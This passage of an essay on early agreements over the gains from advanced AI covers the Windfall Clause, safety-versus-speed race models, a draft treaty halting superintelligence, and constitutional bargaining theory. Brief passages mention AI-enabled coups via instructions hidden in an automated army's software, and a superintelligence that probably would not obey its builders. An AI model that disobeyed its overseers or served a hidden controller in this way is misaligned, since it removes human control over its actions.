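With linear utility the surplus vanishes. Each side wants its exact share of the odds, and together they want everything there is. (The figure is −1 instead of 0 because the model leaves the loser's single unit out of the 10,000 available for a deal.)

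Most people value their tenth house less than their first, but a government that wants to spread an ideology as far as possible may value each extra region as much as the last. *Superintelligence 28* reports that Bostrom expected compromise to be easier than it looks because additional resources benefit people less and less. He also warned that this could become less true, for example if people could use resources to buy more time, rather than entertainment they have no time to enjoy. The technology that makes so many resources available might therefore also weaken the reason for sharing them.

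The surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. Forethought assumed that a losing country would keep a tenth of what it has today. If the loser instead ended up with 1,000 units and the winner with 9,000, each side's certainty equivalent at even odds would be 3,000, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000 even with logarithmic utility.

Forethought also assumed that the two sides agree on the odds. Rivals often don't, and each may think it is the likely winner. With logarithmic utility, a deal is still possible even when both sides are quite overconfident. If both put their own chances at 90%, each will need at least 3,981 units, which leaves some to share. If both put their chances at 95%, each will need at least 6,310, and no division can satisfy them. The limit for two equally confident sides is about 92% with logarithmic utility and about 70% with square-root utility. If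 two governments are each 75% sure of winning, their overconfidence is quite ordinary, but under square-root utility it rules out any deal.

A country with a 1% chance of winning could ask the leader for as much as 880 units, but one with no chance couldn't ask for anything, because the leader gives up nothing by ignoring it. Most countries and nearly all individuals have no chance. The contenders might include them out of generosity or because they have something the contenders need, such as a factory that makes parts for AI chips. Otherwise, an agreement that is fair between the US and China can leave everyone else out. Buchanan and Tullock had the same difficulty with groups that know they are dominant.

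Some deals are worth making even if neither side is risk-averse. If the contest would destroy a tenth of the resources, through war or carelessness, then two sides with linear utility could save about 1,000 units by agreeing, whatever each side's odds of winning. This gain does not depend on a veil of uncertainty, so it remains even when everyone can see who is ahead.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause has the most detailed terms of any rule proposed on this reasoning. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contract in which an AI firm promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The firm would sign voluntarily, before it had any serious prospect of such profits.

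"Extraordinarily large" means roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In an illustrative version, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume world product will be $268 trillion. The firm would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

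The small payments at lower profits are designed to make it harder for a firm to argue later in court that it never meant to be bound, and to let whoever distributes the money practise while the sums are small.

Signing early also makes the promise easier to defend under company law. Directors of a US corporation have to act in its interest, and a gift of hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm made it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $488 billion costs $488 million in expectation, and less after allowing for the delay. They compared this with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million. He later gained more than $5.3 billion from the options. That would have been absurd pay for the head of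 such a small company, but the grant was probably reasonable because so large a gain was unlikely at the time.

The same argument gets weaker as success becomes more likely. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected cost is nearly $49 billion, and directors would need a much better reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that firms with a higher chance of a windfall might promise a smaller share of it. A leader similarly gets better terms in Forethought's model.

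No major AI developer appears to have adopted the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues likened one variant to OpenAI's cap at the time, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. That cap was an arrangement between OpenAI and its investors, whereas the clause would be a contract with an outside body that distributes the money.

### Would firms sign late?

A firm might have a better reason than goodwill to join a windfall clause, since sharing the prize could make the race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined whether it would, starting from a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In that model, each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with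 nothing. A firm that is far ahead can be careful and still win, while close rivals push each other into giving up more safety.

If the winner has to give much of its prize to causes that its rivals also value, losing is less bad and everyone has less reason to hurry. Bova and colleagues modeled a race between two firms that each consider a rival's victory half as bad as disaster. Under their formula, the race has about a 23% chance of ending in disaster. If both firms pledge the entire prize before they know who is ahead, neither has any reason to cut corners, and the modeled risk falls to zero. Each firm does better by joining if it values the donations at least about 60% as much as keeping the money. In the model, the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so no firm can gain by staying out while the others sign.

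The actual Windfall Clause would do much less, because a firm that owes a tenth of its profits would still keep most of the prize. If firms value donations at 60%, the clause would reduce the gap between winning and losing, relative to what the prize is worth to them, by only about 6%.

Bova and colleagues also compared early clauses with late ones, which firms negotiate once they know each other's strength. Late clauses were often easier to agree on. For example, a leader just far enough ahead to have a 50% chance of avoiding disaster can make the race completely safe by pledging to donate 62.5% of the prize. If it values what it donates at 60% of what it keeps, its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, where 1 is the value of keeping the whole prize safely. Because the gain comes from avoiding disaster, it can remain even after firms know who is ahead. This weakens the claim that firms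 must agree early or never, but Bova and colleagues still advised against waiting, since it takes time to win over every competitor and to do the safety research.

They also inferred that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause after learning who was ahead. Their model gives reason to doubt this when there are few firms. A leader that has pledged everything, and values donations at 60%, gets a payoff of 0.6. It can do better by leaving whenever its lead gives it more than a 60% chance of avoiding disaster without the clause. This happens in about 72% of cases in the two-firm example, but in only about 20% with ten firms, because the leader is usually closer to the next firm. So an early clause is least reliable when one firm is well ahead, which is when everyone else most needs it. A legal post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, also argues that satisfactory remedies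 are lacking if a developer breaks the contract.

### Sharing power between states

A bargain between states would have to cover more than money. In Forethought's example, the US and China agree on a fixed division of future resources and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it. A more modest agreement could cover only certain kinds of resources or last for, say, twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

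A short term limits the damage from a bad agreement, but it also makes the veil thinner. Whichever state is stronger when the agreement expires can demand a better deal, which would undo much of the benefit of agreeing early. If both states anticipate the expiry, they may race to be the stronger one by then. Forethought accepted that an agreement of this kind might unravel before it expired.

States could also agree early on rules for space, a narrower subject. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry in space could turn a brief technical lead into enormous wealth without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that if international law clearly prohibited exclusive claims, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. They also suggested a temporary ban on sending settlement probes out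 of the Solar System. No country yet knows whether it would be the first to send them, so each would be giving up only a chance it might never have.

Private individuals could also make trades while the outcome is uncertain. Forethought imagined Annie, who does not mind risk, and Bob, who does. Each will receive 100 units if AI makes the world very rich and 10 if it does not, with equal probability. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the world becomes rich, and she promises him 8 if it does not. Annie's expected holdings rise from 55 units to 66. Bob's prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 32 units or so, and are now worth as much as a guaranteed 35 or more. But contracts like this depend on rules about who will own the new wealth. If a government holds it in common or forbids its sale, Bob will have nothing to pay with, and many courts would not enforce a promise of income that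 he has no right to yet.

The obvious objection to sharing power this way is that the agreement may be unenforceable, because states have no court above them. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises.

### Rules against a domestic power grab

Today, even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and police, who can desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that AI could remove this check. An automated army might obey one person completely, or someone inside the company that built it might hide instructions in its software. A leader already in office could use such an army to stay in power.

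Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed domestic rules against AI-enabled coups in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, among other measures, keeping the most capable AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Developers could also set norms for how AI advisers behave, so that an adviser might refuse to help a politician pursue a narrow personal interest.

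The argument for adopting such rules early differs from the argument for a deal between the US and China, because hardly any citizen has a real chance of seizing the state. In the surplus model, hardly any citizen would therefore have anything to offer. But citizens now have other kinds of power. They vote, serve on juries and in the army, and do work the government cannot do without. A rule adopted today can draw on this power before automation reduces it.

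Most people don't need a veil of uncertainty to oppose a coup, because they already know they would be among its victims. Uncertainty matters for the few who might succeed, such as a head of government or the head of a frontier developer. Each of them may support limits for fear that one of the others will seize power first. This resembles Brennan and Buchanan's lottery, in which the prize is the power to imprison anybody. But a president who already commands the army knows that his odds are better than anyone else's, so he has less reason to support limits.

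### Removing the prize

Rivals could agree that nobody will try to win the race to superintelligence, instead of agreeing to divide what the winner gets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under the draft, the US and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which could take decades.

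The treaty would forbid anyone to train a new AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². This would rule out training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Without that restriction, a limit that was adequate at the start would be 27 times too high after three years.

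Scher and colleagues wanted to act early because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, chips become harder to track as they spread, and governments might start building secret facilities. None of these reasons depends on who is ahead. They mentioned that perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence, but they mainly argued that a superintelligence probably would not obey. They thought even a 10% chance of human extinction was unacceptable, and they admitted that the US would lose its lead under the treaty.

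Forethought's figures suggest that fear of losing would not be enough to persuade either side to stop. Under a permanent halt, each side would keep the 10 units it has today, while a race at even odds is worth 100 units to each. A side would prefer the halt only if its chance of winning were below 25%, and both sides' chances cannot be that low when one of them is bound to win. But if the race also had a 10% chance of killing everyone, both sides would prefer a permanent halt to a race at even odds, provided each considered extinction more than nine times as large a drop from its present position as losing the race, which most people probably would.

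But the proposed halt would be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggested lifting it once researchers have shown over several years that they can make AI pursue the right goals, and once other safeguards exist. Each side could therefore still hope to win later, and the two would still have to agree on how to share what the winner gets.

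## The case for waiting until more is known

A government that signed one of these agreements today might give up part of the Sun's output without knowing what anyone could do with it, or ban a kind of AI model that later turns out to be harmless. People who favour waiting think that rules written with so little knowledge will probably be bad, even if every party means well.

People often cannot predict how a rule will affect them because they don't know how it will affect anyone. Suppose two countries are discussing a limit on how many AI chips each may own. To tell whether the limit would slow anyone down, they need to know whether progress will come mainly from more chips or from better methods. Once they know that, they will also know which of them the limit would hurt more. The facts they need to write a good rule would also set them against each other. This is a severe case of what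 Vermeule called lost information.

People can know how a rule will work without knowing what position they will hold under it. Two people who agree that one will cut a cake and the other will choose the first piece understand the rule, even if they don't yet know who will cut. Nobody needs a technology forecast to see what is wrong with letting one person imprison anyone he likes. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for detailed rules on how to build or use advanced AI than for rules that spread power or forbid its worst abuses.

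### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a new technology can still take many forms, and that its effects appear only after people have deployed it widely and come to depend on it.

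Early rules can also preserve early mistakes. Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that the findings of one scientist, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, came to determine a limit for safe exposure that was wrong.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that could be reversed quickly and cheaply, rather than simply to wait. He studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US Space Shuttle. All of them took years to build and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, so mistakes were very expensive to correct. Many small units usually cost more to run than a few large ones, but they are easier to change. People can know how hard a type of project is to change before they know much about the particular technology.

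This advice counts against a permanent division of the world's future resources, which nobody could easily correct. It counts at least as strongly against a race that ends in a decisive strategic advantage. Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or countries narrows everyone's options, because the competitors all try to get ahead on the same path. He gives little support to a delay in which the rivals keep racing.

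Collingridge held that learning by trial and error requires the groups involved to share power and each have a veto. That is close to the unanimity Buchanan and Tullock wanted for constitutional decisions. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never said how to decide which groups a technology affects, or how to give them any influence over it.

### Binding people not yet born

Even a rule that everyone alive accepts may be unfair to people who come later. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison, quoted in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years. He had estimated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would die in roughly that time.

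Madison replied that later generations also inherit the improvements earlier ones made, and may fairly owe something in return. He worried, too, that property would lose value as each expiry date approached. These are good reasons not to let every law lapse at once, but they do not show that the living may bind their successors forever.

A veil of uncertainty does little to protect those successors. Even if two governments don't know which of them will lead in AI, both know that they represent people who are alive now. They could agree, on terms fair to both, to use up a resource that their citizens' grandchildren will need.

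In the past, later generations could amend, reinterpret or ignore an old rule. Forethought argues that AGI could make commitments binding indefinitely, so later generations would lose these options. But even without an agreement, people born under a ruler who has locked in his power cannot revise his rules, and nobody will have tried to make those rules fair.

### Time to reflect

Some writers on the long-term future want humanity to put off all irreversible decisions until it has thought much harder about them. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection" before ambitious and irreversible technological projects, and that MacAskill suggested it might last a million years.

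The argument depends on how long the future could be. If people could flourish for another 100 million years, putting off the most important choices for 1,000 years would use up only 0.001% of that time. If the extra thought raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, the gain would be about 1,000 times the loss from the delay.

People could also make bargains they come to see as foolish even before they learn the outcome. In its paper on early agreements, Forethought imagines someone who gives away his claim to future resources because he can't picture wanting more than he has, and later thinks of many uses for them. Most countries stop children from signing long-term contracts for a similar reason.

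In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. People could also sell their claims on future resources for too little, making a few buyers very rich. If AI has taken over most paid work by then, the sellers will have no easy way to earn back what they lost.

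A long reflection requires everyone to take part. If one country pauses to think while its rival keeps building, the rival may make the irreversible decision for both. People who want to wait therefore need an early rule that makes everyone wait. Forethought suggests, for example, that countries agree now to restrict claims on resources in space, with the restrictions taking effect only once an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a rule leaves open who should eventually own these resources, and governments that think large-scale space industry is far off would give up very little by agreeing to it.

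### How news can destroy a bargain

Waiting usually brings knowledge, but some knowledge does harm if it arrives before people have made a deal. Suppose two farmers have different land, so that in a wet year the first harvests 100 sacks of grain and the second 25, and in a dry year the figures are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree now to pool their harvests and split them equally, each will get 62.5 sacks in either kind of year. With square-root utility, each values farming alone only as much as a guaranteed 56.25 sacks, so both gain from the pool.

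Now suppose a forecaster announces next year's weather before the farmers have agreed to share their harvests. The farmer who expects the good harvest will refuse to share it. Before the announcement, each farmer would therefore have given as much as 6.25 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet. The forecast produces no grain, and once it reveals who will be poor, the farmers can no longer insure against it.

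Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to wait until they had finished trading before telling them what would happen. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

He qualified this argument. In the simplest version of his model, people can only exchange what they already have, but real people can also use news to produce more. If the forecast helps each farmer choose better seed and harvest six extra sacks in any weather, both will want to hear it, even if they lose the pool. News also does no harm to people who have already traded, so if the farmers agree to share before they hear the forecast, they get both the insurance and the better seed.

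In a race to build advanced AI, news about who is ahead makes it harder to agree on how to share the gains, because the leader has less reason to share. News about what AI can do and how it goes wrong helps all the rivals make better decisions. Joint research on AI safety might bring mostly this second kind of news, but ordinary competition brings both. Hirshleifer's result therefore favours settling the shares early and leaving decisions about how to use the technology until people understand it better.

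Hirshleifer's example of a horse race helps to explain why rivals might wait for more information even when it isn't worth the wait. The race costs $100 to run and gives society knowledge worth only $5. Owners who each believe that their own horse is the fastest may still pay for the race together, because each expects to win money from the others. Similarly, two governments that each expect next year's models to show that they are ahead will both want to put off a deal, though at least one of them will be wrong.

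### How much must people learn?

The two-power model gives a rough estimate of how valuable new knowledge must be to justify waiting. If a year's delay shifts the odds from even to 90:10 in either side's favor, the surplus falls from 9,800 units to 6,016. By this measure, waiting is justified only if what the two sides learn is worth more than 3,784 units, or about 38% of everything they have to share.

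As before, though, part of the fall is only a shift in bargaining power. If the two sides still make a deal next year and split its surplus equally, the leader will get 6,989 units and the other side 3,011. Neither side knows today which it will be, and with logarithmic utility each values the prospect at 4,587 units. An even split today would give each side 5,000, so waiting leaves each only 413 units worse off.

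Suppose an early deal might contain a hidden flaw that a year of study would certainly find. If the flaw would waste half of the resources, both sides do better to wait when its probability is above about 12%. A treaty on a technology that does not exist yet could easily be that risky.

But one side may win outright before they reach a deal. The table shows how likely a flaw must be to justify waiting, for different chances of an outright win.

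| Chance that one side wins before a deal | If the flaw wastes half of the resources | If the flaw leaves each side with 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 10% | 68% | 6% |
| 20% | Never worth waiting | 10% |

A small risk of losing the chance to make a deal outweighs a large risk of an ordinary mistake. If the risk of losing that chance is 20%, both sides should sign even if they are certain that the deal will waste half of what they have. The figures in the right-hand column support waiting much more strongly, because a mistake that ruins everything is worth avoiding even if it is unlikely.

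These figures count only how much each side controls, and the model leaves out the harm of using resources for the wrong purposes. Many people who favour a long reflection are more afraid of that harm, for example the creation of vast numbers of AI systems that can suffer and are given no rights.

### Safeguards on early deals

Some safeguards would limit the damage from a bad early deal without ruling out every deal. Forethought considers capping how much anyone could commit at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

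Forethought had private deals in mind, but the same cap would also work well in the two-power model. If each side promises the other 10% of whatever it wins, the winner gets 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000. At even odds, each side values this deal at 3,000 units, compared with 100 for a race and 5,000 for an even split. The capped deal therefore provides 59% of the gain that an even split would bring over a race, because the first thousand units matter far more to a loser than the next four thousand. The cap preserves much of the insurance but does little to keep power balanced, since the winner would still be nine times as strong as the loser.

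Another safeguard is to let somebody cancel a deal that was clearly unwise. Courts can already release people from a contract on grounds such as duress or mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests widening these grounds and letting the parties name a future AI model to decide whether their deal was badly conceived, given what they could have known at the time.

The loser of any bet regrets making it, so the judge would have to tell that regret from a real mistake. Errors could greatly reduce the value of an agreement. A one-in-five chance that the winner will escape from an even split lowers the split's value to each side today from 5,000 units to about 2,290. Rivals would also have to trust a model that one of them might control by then.

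Forethought also considers requiring people to pass a test before making such deals. This might have helped Russians with vouchers, but people already disagree about how much someone should understand before donating an organ or choosing euthanasia. It is also hard to imagine who would set the test for a president.

Expiry dates answer Jefferson's objection most directly, and Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed. Because AI might compress decades of change into a few years, a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years. Temporary terms can also make an institution easier to start, as they did for Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network. Between rivals, however, temporary terms favour whichever side is stronger when the terms expire.

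A more promising option is to limit what early deals cover. Forethought suggests that they could settle who owns future resources without settling what anyone does with them. This follows the order that worked for the farmers, who shared the risk before they learned about the weather. The parties would still have to define what they are sharing, which is hard if the most valuable resource turns out to be something nobody has thought of.

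### Fixing the procedure first

In *Idea* (2026), MacAskill proposed another way to divide the work between now and later. Governments would agree in advance to hold a convention when AI reaches a defined threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by measures of AI ability, investment and economic growth. The US would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for a month. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, and the delegates would together draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and rights for digital beings.

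The threshold should come late enough for political leaders to take an intelligence explosion seriously and for AI to help them think about it, but before any country is far more powerful than all the others. In terms of constitutional choice, MacAskill wants a moment when people know a good deal about what rules will do but cannot yet be sure who will gain from them. There may be no such moment, since in the example of the chip limit the countries learn what the rule will do and who will gain from it at the same time.

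The plan also depends on the leader being more than a month ahead, since otherwise it might not dare to pause. MacAskill expects that the US would still have the final say, and compares this with the United Nations Charter, which he says the US wrote almost entirely. That makes the plan easier for the US to accept, but it leaves out the rule for reaching decisions, which Buchanan and Tullock considered the most important part of a constitution. Other countries that wanted a real vote would have a better chance of getting one now than at a convention where the US already has a clear lead.

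MacAskill gives several reasons for the US to still take part. A pause might discourage rivals from stealing US models or attacking first, and current leaders may fear what an intelligence explosion would do to them. He thinks the strongest alternative to his plan is to write detailed rules as soon as possible, but that this would give up the chance to use better knowledge and AI advice. He also expects that setting a date for a convention would encourage people to draft rules beforehand, as often happens with new constitutions.

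One reader replied that the proposal does not cover what happens if there is no intelligence explosion. Governments might wait for a convention that never comes, while harm from gradual progress builds up. Or AI might pass the benchmarks without an explosion following, and the convention would meet too early. The reader also thought that many leaders would see the exercise as a waste of time, although some might offer larger concessions because they expected never to have to honour them. Such concessions are easy to win, but a government that never expected to honour them will not have prepared to do so.

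## The case that power, not uncertainty, decides which rules are made

Sceptics emphasise what each party could get without an agreement. People who want early rules for AI and people who want to wait both put much less weight on this, and assume that what the parties know will largely decide what they agree to. Sceptics argue that people who write constitutions usually know their own interests well enough to bargain for them. A large political party does not need to foresee thirty years of elections to know that it will gain from a voting system that favours large parties. The resulting rules reflect how strong each side was at the time.

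### What people could hold by force

Buchanan later offered a rival to the account in the *Calculus*. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined two people on an island with no law and no property. Each can produce food, steal the other's or guard his own, and they adjust until neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour. Buchanan called the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from his colleague Winston Bush. It depends on their strength, skill and surroundings, and it can be very unequal. Brennan and Brooks (2012), in *Buchanan on Freedom*, read him as saying that anarchy leaves people without rights more than it violates them. Each of the two still knows roughly what he can hold.

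Two people who steal from each other and guard against theft both gain by agreeing to do less of each, since neither activity produces anything. Suppose, using Buchanan's figures, that A can hold 10 units of goods by force and B can hold 2. If they disarm and each gains 5, A has 15 and B has 7. They have agreed unanimously without a veil of uncertainty, since both know what they would get by fighting. A still has more than twice as much as B because B would get so much less by fighting.

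An agreement to disarm is not always enough. If B is bad at farming but good at stealing, he may live better by stealing than on his own crops, and he will then reject a rule under which each keeps what he grows. A can win him over by first giving him some goods or land. On this account, a poor person's bargaining power may come from the harm he can do, and someone who can neither harm nor help the strong gets nothing.

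If A could seize whatever B produced, B might agree to work for A in return for a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan called this a slave contract. He admitted that it was a "somewhat tortuous" way to look at slavery, but he wanted his theory to cover every degree of inequality. Both sides gain compared with fighting, so both would agree to the contract, which is a serious problem for anyone who takes unanimous consent as proof that a rule is fair.

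### When strength shifts

Each party to such a contract would like to break it while the other keeps it. In another of Buchanan's examples, A gets 19 and B gets 7 if both keep their word. A could get 22 by cheating alone, and B could get 11, but if both cheat, A gets only 9 and B gets 2. Two people can keep each other honest because each knows the other will retaliate. In a large group, one person's cheating hardly affects what the others do, so the members need somebody to enforce the contract, and it is hard to see who would restrain the enforcer.

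Relative strength also changes over time. The table continues the example in which A could first hold 10 units and B could hold 2.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| What each could hold by force at first | 10 | 2 |
| First contract | 15 | 7 |
| What each could hold by force later | 6 | 6 |
| Revised contract | 13 | 9 |

Once A believes that a fight would leave them equal, the first contract looks fragile, because B would lose only 1 unit if it collapsed, while A would lose 9. A may therefore offer B a better deal to keep the peace, and Buchanan supposed that they might settle on 13 for A and 9 for B. These terms still favour A, since each would now get 11 if they shared the gain from peace equally, as they did in the first contract.

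The contract can change without a fight if A merely thinks B has become stronger. But nobody can observe the natural distribution while peace lasts, so A and B may misjudge it or disagree about it. In a large community, no one person can threaten to bring back anarchy, and the pressure for change comes through the officials who enforce the law. Buchanan expected these officials to become reluctant to punish people for breaking rules that no longer matched the balance of strength. He also warned that people who benefit from the old rules may refuse to give anything up, especially if they control the government, and that this could end in revolution.

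### Can the two books be reconciled?

In the *Calculus*, people are so unsure how a voting rule will affect them that they negotiate as equals in that one respect. Buchanan dropped this assumption in 1975 because he thought a case for law would be stronger if it also worked for people who knew they were unequal.

Hartmut Kliemt's foreword to a later edition of *The Limits of Liberty* treats it and the *Calculus* as complementary. The 1975 book explains how people come to have rights, and the *Calculus* explains how people who already have rights would choose their voting rules. But Buchanan did not keep these stages separate. Someone who could do nearly as well by fighting may need a further reason to join the agreement. Buchanan suggested that if this person expected a low income, a promise to fund public services with progressive income taxes might persuade him. Anyone with a good alternative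 to agreement can bargain over taxes and voting rules as well as property.

The two accounts fit together better if strength sets the least each side will accept and uncertainty affects how much is left to share. Forethought's model already works this way, because it measures each side's strength by its odds of winning. When everyone knows who would win, the two sides can gain only what they save by not fighting, as on Buchanan's island.

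### How assemblies bargain

Many people who have written constitutions could see what they stood to gain. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), by the political theorist Jon Elster, draws mostly on the United States and France in the 1780s and on Eastern Europe after 1989. Elster sorted the motives of constitution-makers into interest, passion and reason, and defined reason as an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights.

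Self-interest was easy to see in constitution-making. In 1992 the Czech parliament decided to create a Senate, and many people saw this as an offer of seats to Czech members of the federal Czechoslovak parliament if they voted to abolish the federation. They did so, but the Czech parliament did not give them the seats, and three years later nobody had scheduled elections to the Senate.

Parties were just as calculating. Small ones pressed for seats in proportion to votes, and large ones typically preferred single-member districts, which turn a lead in votes into a larger lead in seats. Parliaments that wrote constitutions mostly favoured parliament over the president, and those with a single chamber usually kept a single chamber. Parties and parliaments can see such advantages without looking far ahead, so a veil of uncertainty can have little influence on the choice of rules whose main effects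 come soon.

Force outside the assembly mattered too. In July 1789, Louis XVI gathered troops near Versailles, where France's National Assembly was meeting. When the Assembly asked him to remove them, he claimed they were there to control Paris and offered to move the Assembly to a town further away. The Assembly could not accept, because moving would have lost it the support of the Paris crowds. The Bastille fell soon afterwards, and the king agreed to send the troops away. In Poland's 1989 talks, the government's negotiators warned the opposition of a Soviet invasion as something neither side wanted, taking care not to present it as a threat.

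Elster noticed that groups seldom admit in public to pursuing their own interests. Large parties talk instead about stable government, and small ones about broad representation. He added that these appeals would be pointless if nobody cared about the public good. Seidman (2009), in *Comments on Elster*, asked whether interest, passion and reason can be kept apart. When a party's principles and interests favor the same rule, its speeches alone cannot show which of them motivated it.

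After Communist rule ended in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the law for electing the assembly that would draft a new constitution. Single-member districts would have let their movement, Civic Forum, sweep the elections. They chose a proportional system instead because they wanted every political tendency in the new parliament, including the Communists. Elster's account relies partly on one of Havel's close collaborators, who had reason to describe the decision favorably. Still, Civic Forum gave up seats in an election it expected to win, and neither weakness nor uncertainty explains that well.

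Passion can lead people to make harsher rules than their interests require. In 1990 and 1991, ethnic Bulgarians used their control of constitution-making to adopt some of the most illiberal provisions in the region, at the expense of a Turkish-speaking Muslim minority. They could be confident that they would never belong to that minority, so uncertainty about their own future position did not restrain them.

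Elster's observations about timing suggest that AI rules may be hard to settle early. Countries seldom write constitutions except in a crisis, when fear and threats make good rules harder to write. But without a crisis they may fail to agree at all, as Canada did after 1982 and Poland after 1992. People may feel the least need for a rule when they know least about who will gain from it.

### Rules that nobody agreed to

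The political theorist Russell Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, rejected the comparison of a constitution to a contract. The state usually enforces ordinary contracts, but nobody outside a society enforces its constitution. He preferred David Hume's idea that people acquiesce in their government without having consented to it. Hardin argued that founding a constitution is a huge act of coordination, and that people keep to the constitution afterwards largely because it is hard to get everyone to switch to new rules together.

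Even when everyone gains from a common rule, the choice of rule can favour whoever would lose least without one. The political scientist Jack Knight argued in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) that institutions are by-products of conflict over how gains are shared. Suppose two railway companies would both gain from using the same gauge, the width between the rails. In invented figures, each earns 10 if both use its own gauge and 6 if both use the other's. If they use different gauges, the large company still earns 5 from its own network, while the small one earns 1. The large company would therefore lose only 1 by refusing to give in, and the small one would lose 5, so the small company will probably accept the large one's gauge.

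Suppose the small company grows until the two are equal. Buchanan's account suggests that they will renegotiate. Hardin's suggests that they may not, because neither can gain by changing gauge alone and replacing all the track is expensive. *Constitutional stability*, an article in the journal *Constitutional Political Economy*, says Hardin's view gives a more satisfying explanation of how constitutions become self-enforcing.

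That explanation works only while people need each other. If the growing company could earn 8 on its own, it would do better to abandon the common gauge, which gives it only 6. An early rule on AI might similarly last if enough people came to depend on it, but a developer or government with a decisive strategic advantage might not depend on anyone.

### Strong now and unsure of later

The best reply to the sceptics is that powerful people do write the rules, but they may not stay powerful. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg developed this argument in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). On his insurance theory, a party that expects to lose office one day has a reason to create a strong constitutional court, because the court will protect it from its successors. J. Mark Ramseyer had made a similar argument in 1994, comparing the United States, where each party expects to lose office from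 time to time, with Japan, where one party had governed for decades and controlled the judges more tightly.

Suppose a party gets 10 from holding office and nothing from being in opposition when no court restrains it, but 8 in office and 5 in opposition when there is a strong court. A party with a 60% chance of holding office in future expects 6 without the court and 6.8 with it, so it will accept the court. A party with a 90% chance expects 9 without it and 7.7 with it, so it will refuse. The dividing line is about 71%, or somewhat higher for a party that dislikes risk. Both parties may be equally able to write the rules today, and they choose differently only because one is less sure of holding office in future.

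Uncertainty about future elections helps explain why several East European countries, above all Hungary, created strong constitutional courts. Elster could not explain this by the interests of the institutions involved, because no constitutional court took part in writing the new constitutions. Parties that could not tell who would win the next few elections had reason to want a court's protection. But Elster also thought that the Hungarians might not have foreseen how strong their court would become, and if they didn't, they are unlikely to have intended that strength as insurance.

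Ginsburg's comparison of new democracies in Asia is more direct evidence. In South Korea, several evenly matched political factions shaped the 1987 constitution and created a strong court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the move to democracy, the court gained power more slowly.

In the insurance theory, power explains who writes the rules and whom they mainly protect, while uncertainty explains why powerful people accept limits at all. The veil covers only those with a real chance of ruling. A group that never expects to hold office benefits only to the extent that it needs the same protection the powerful would need in opposition.

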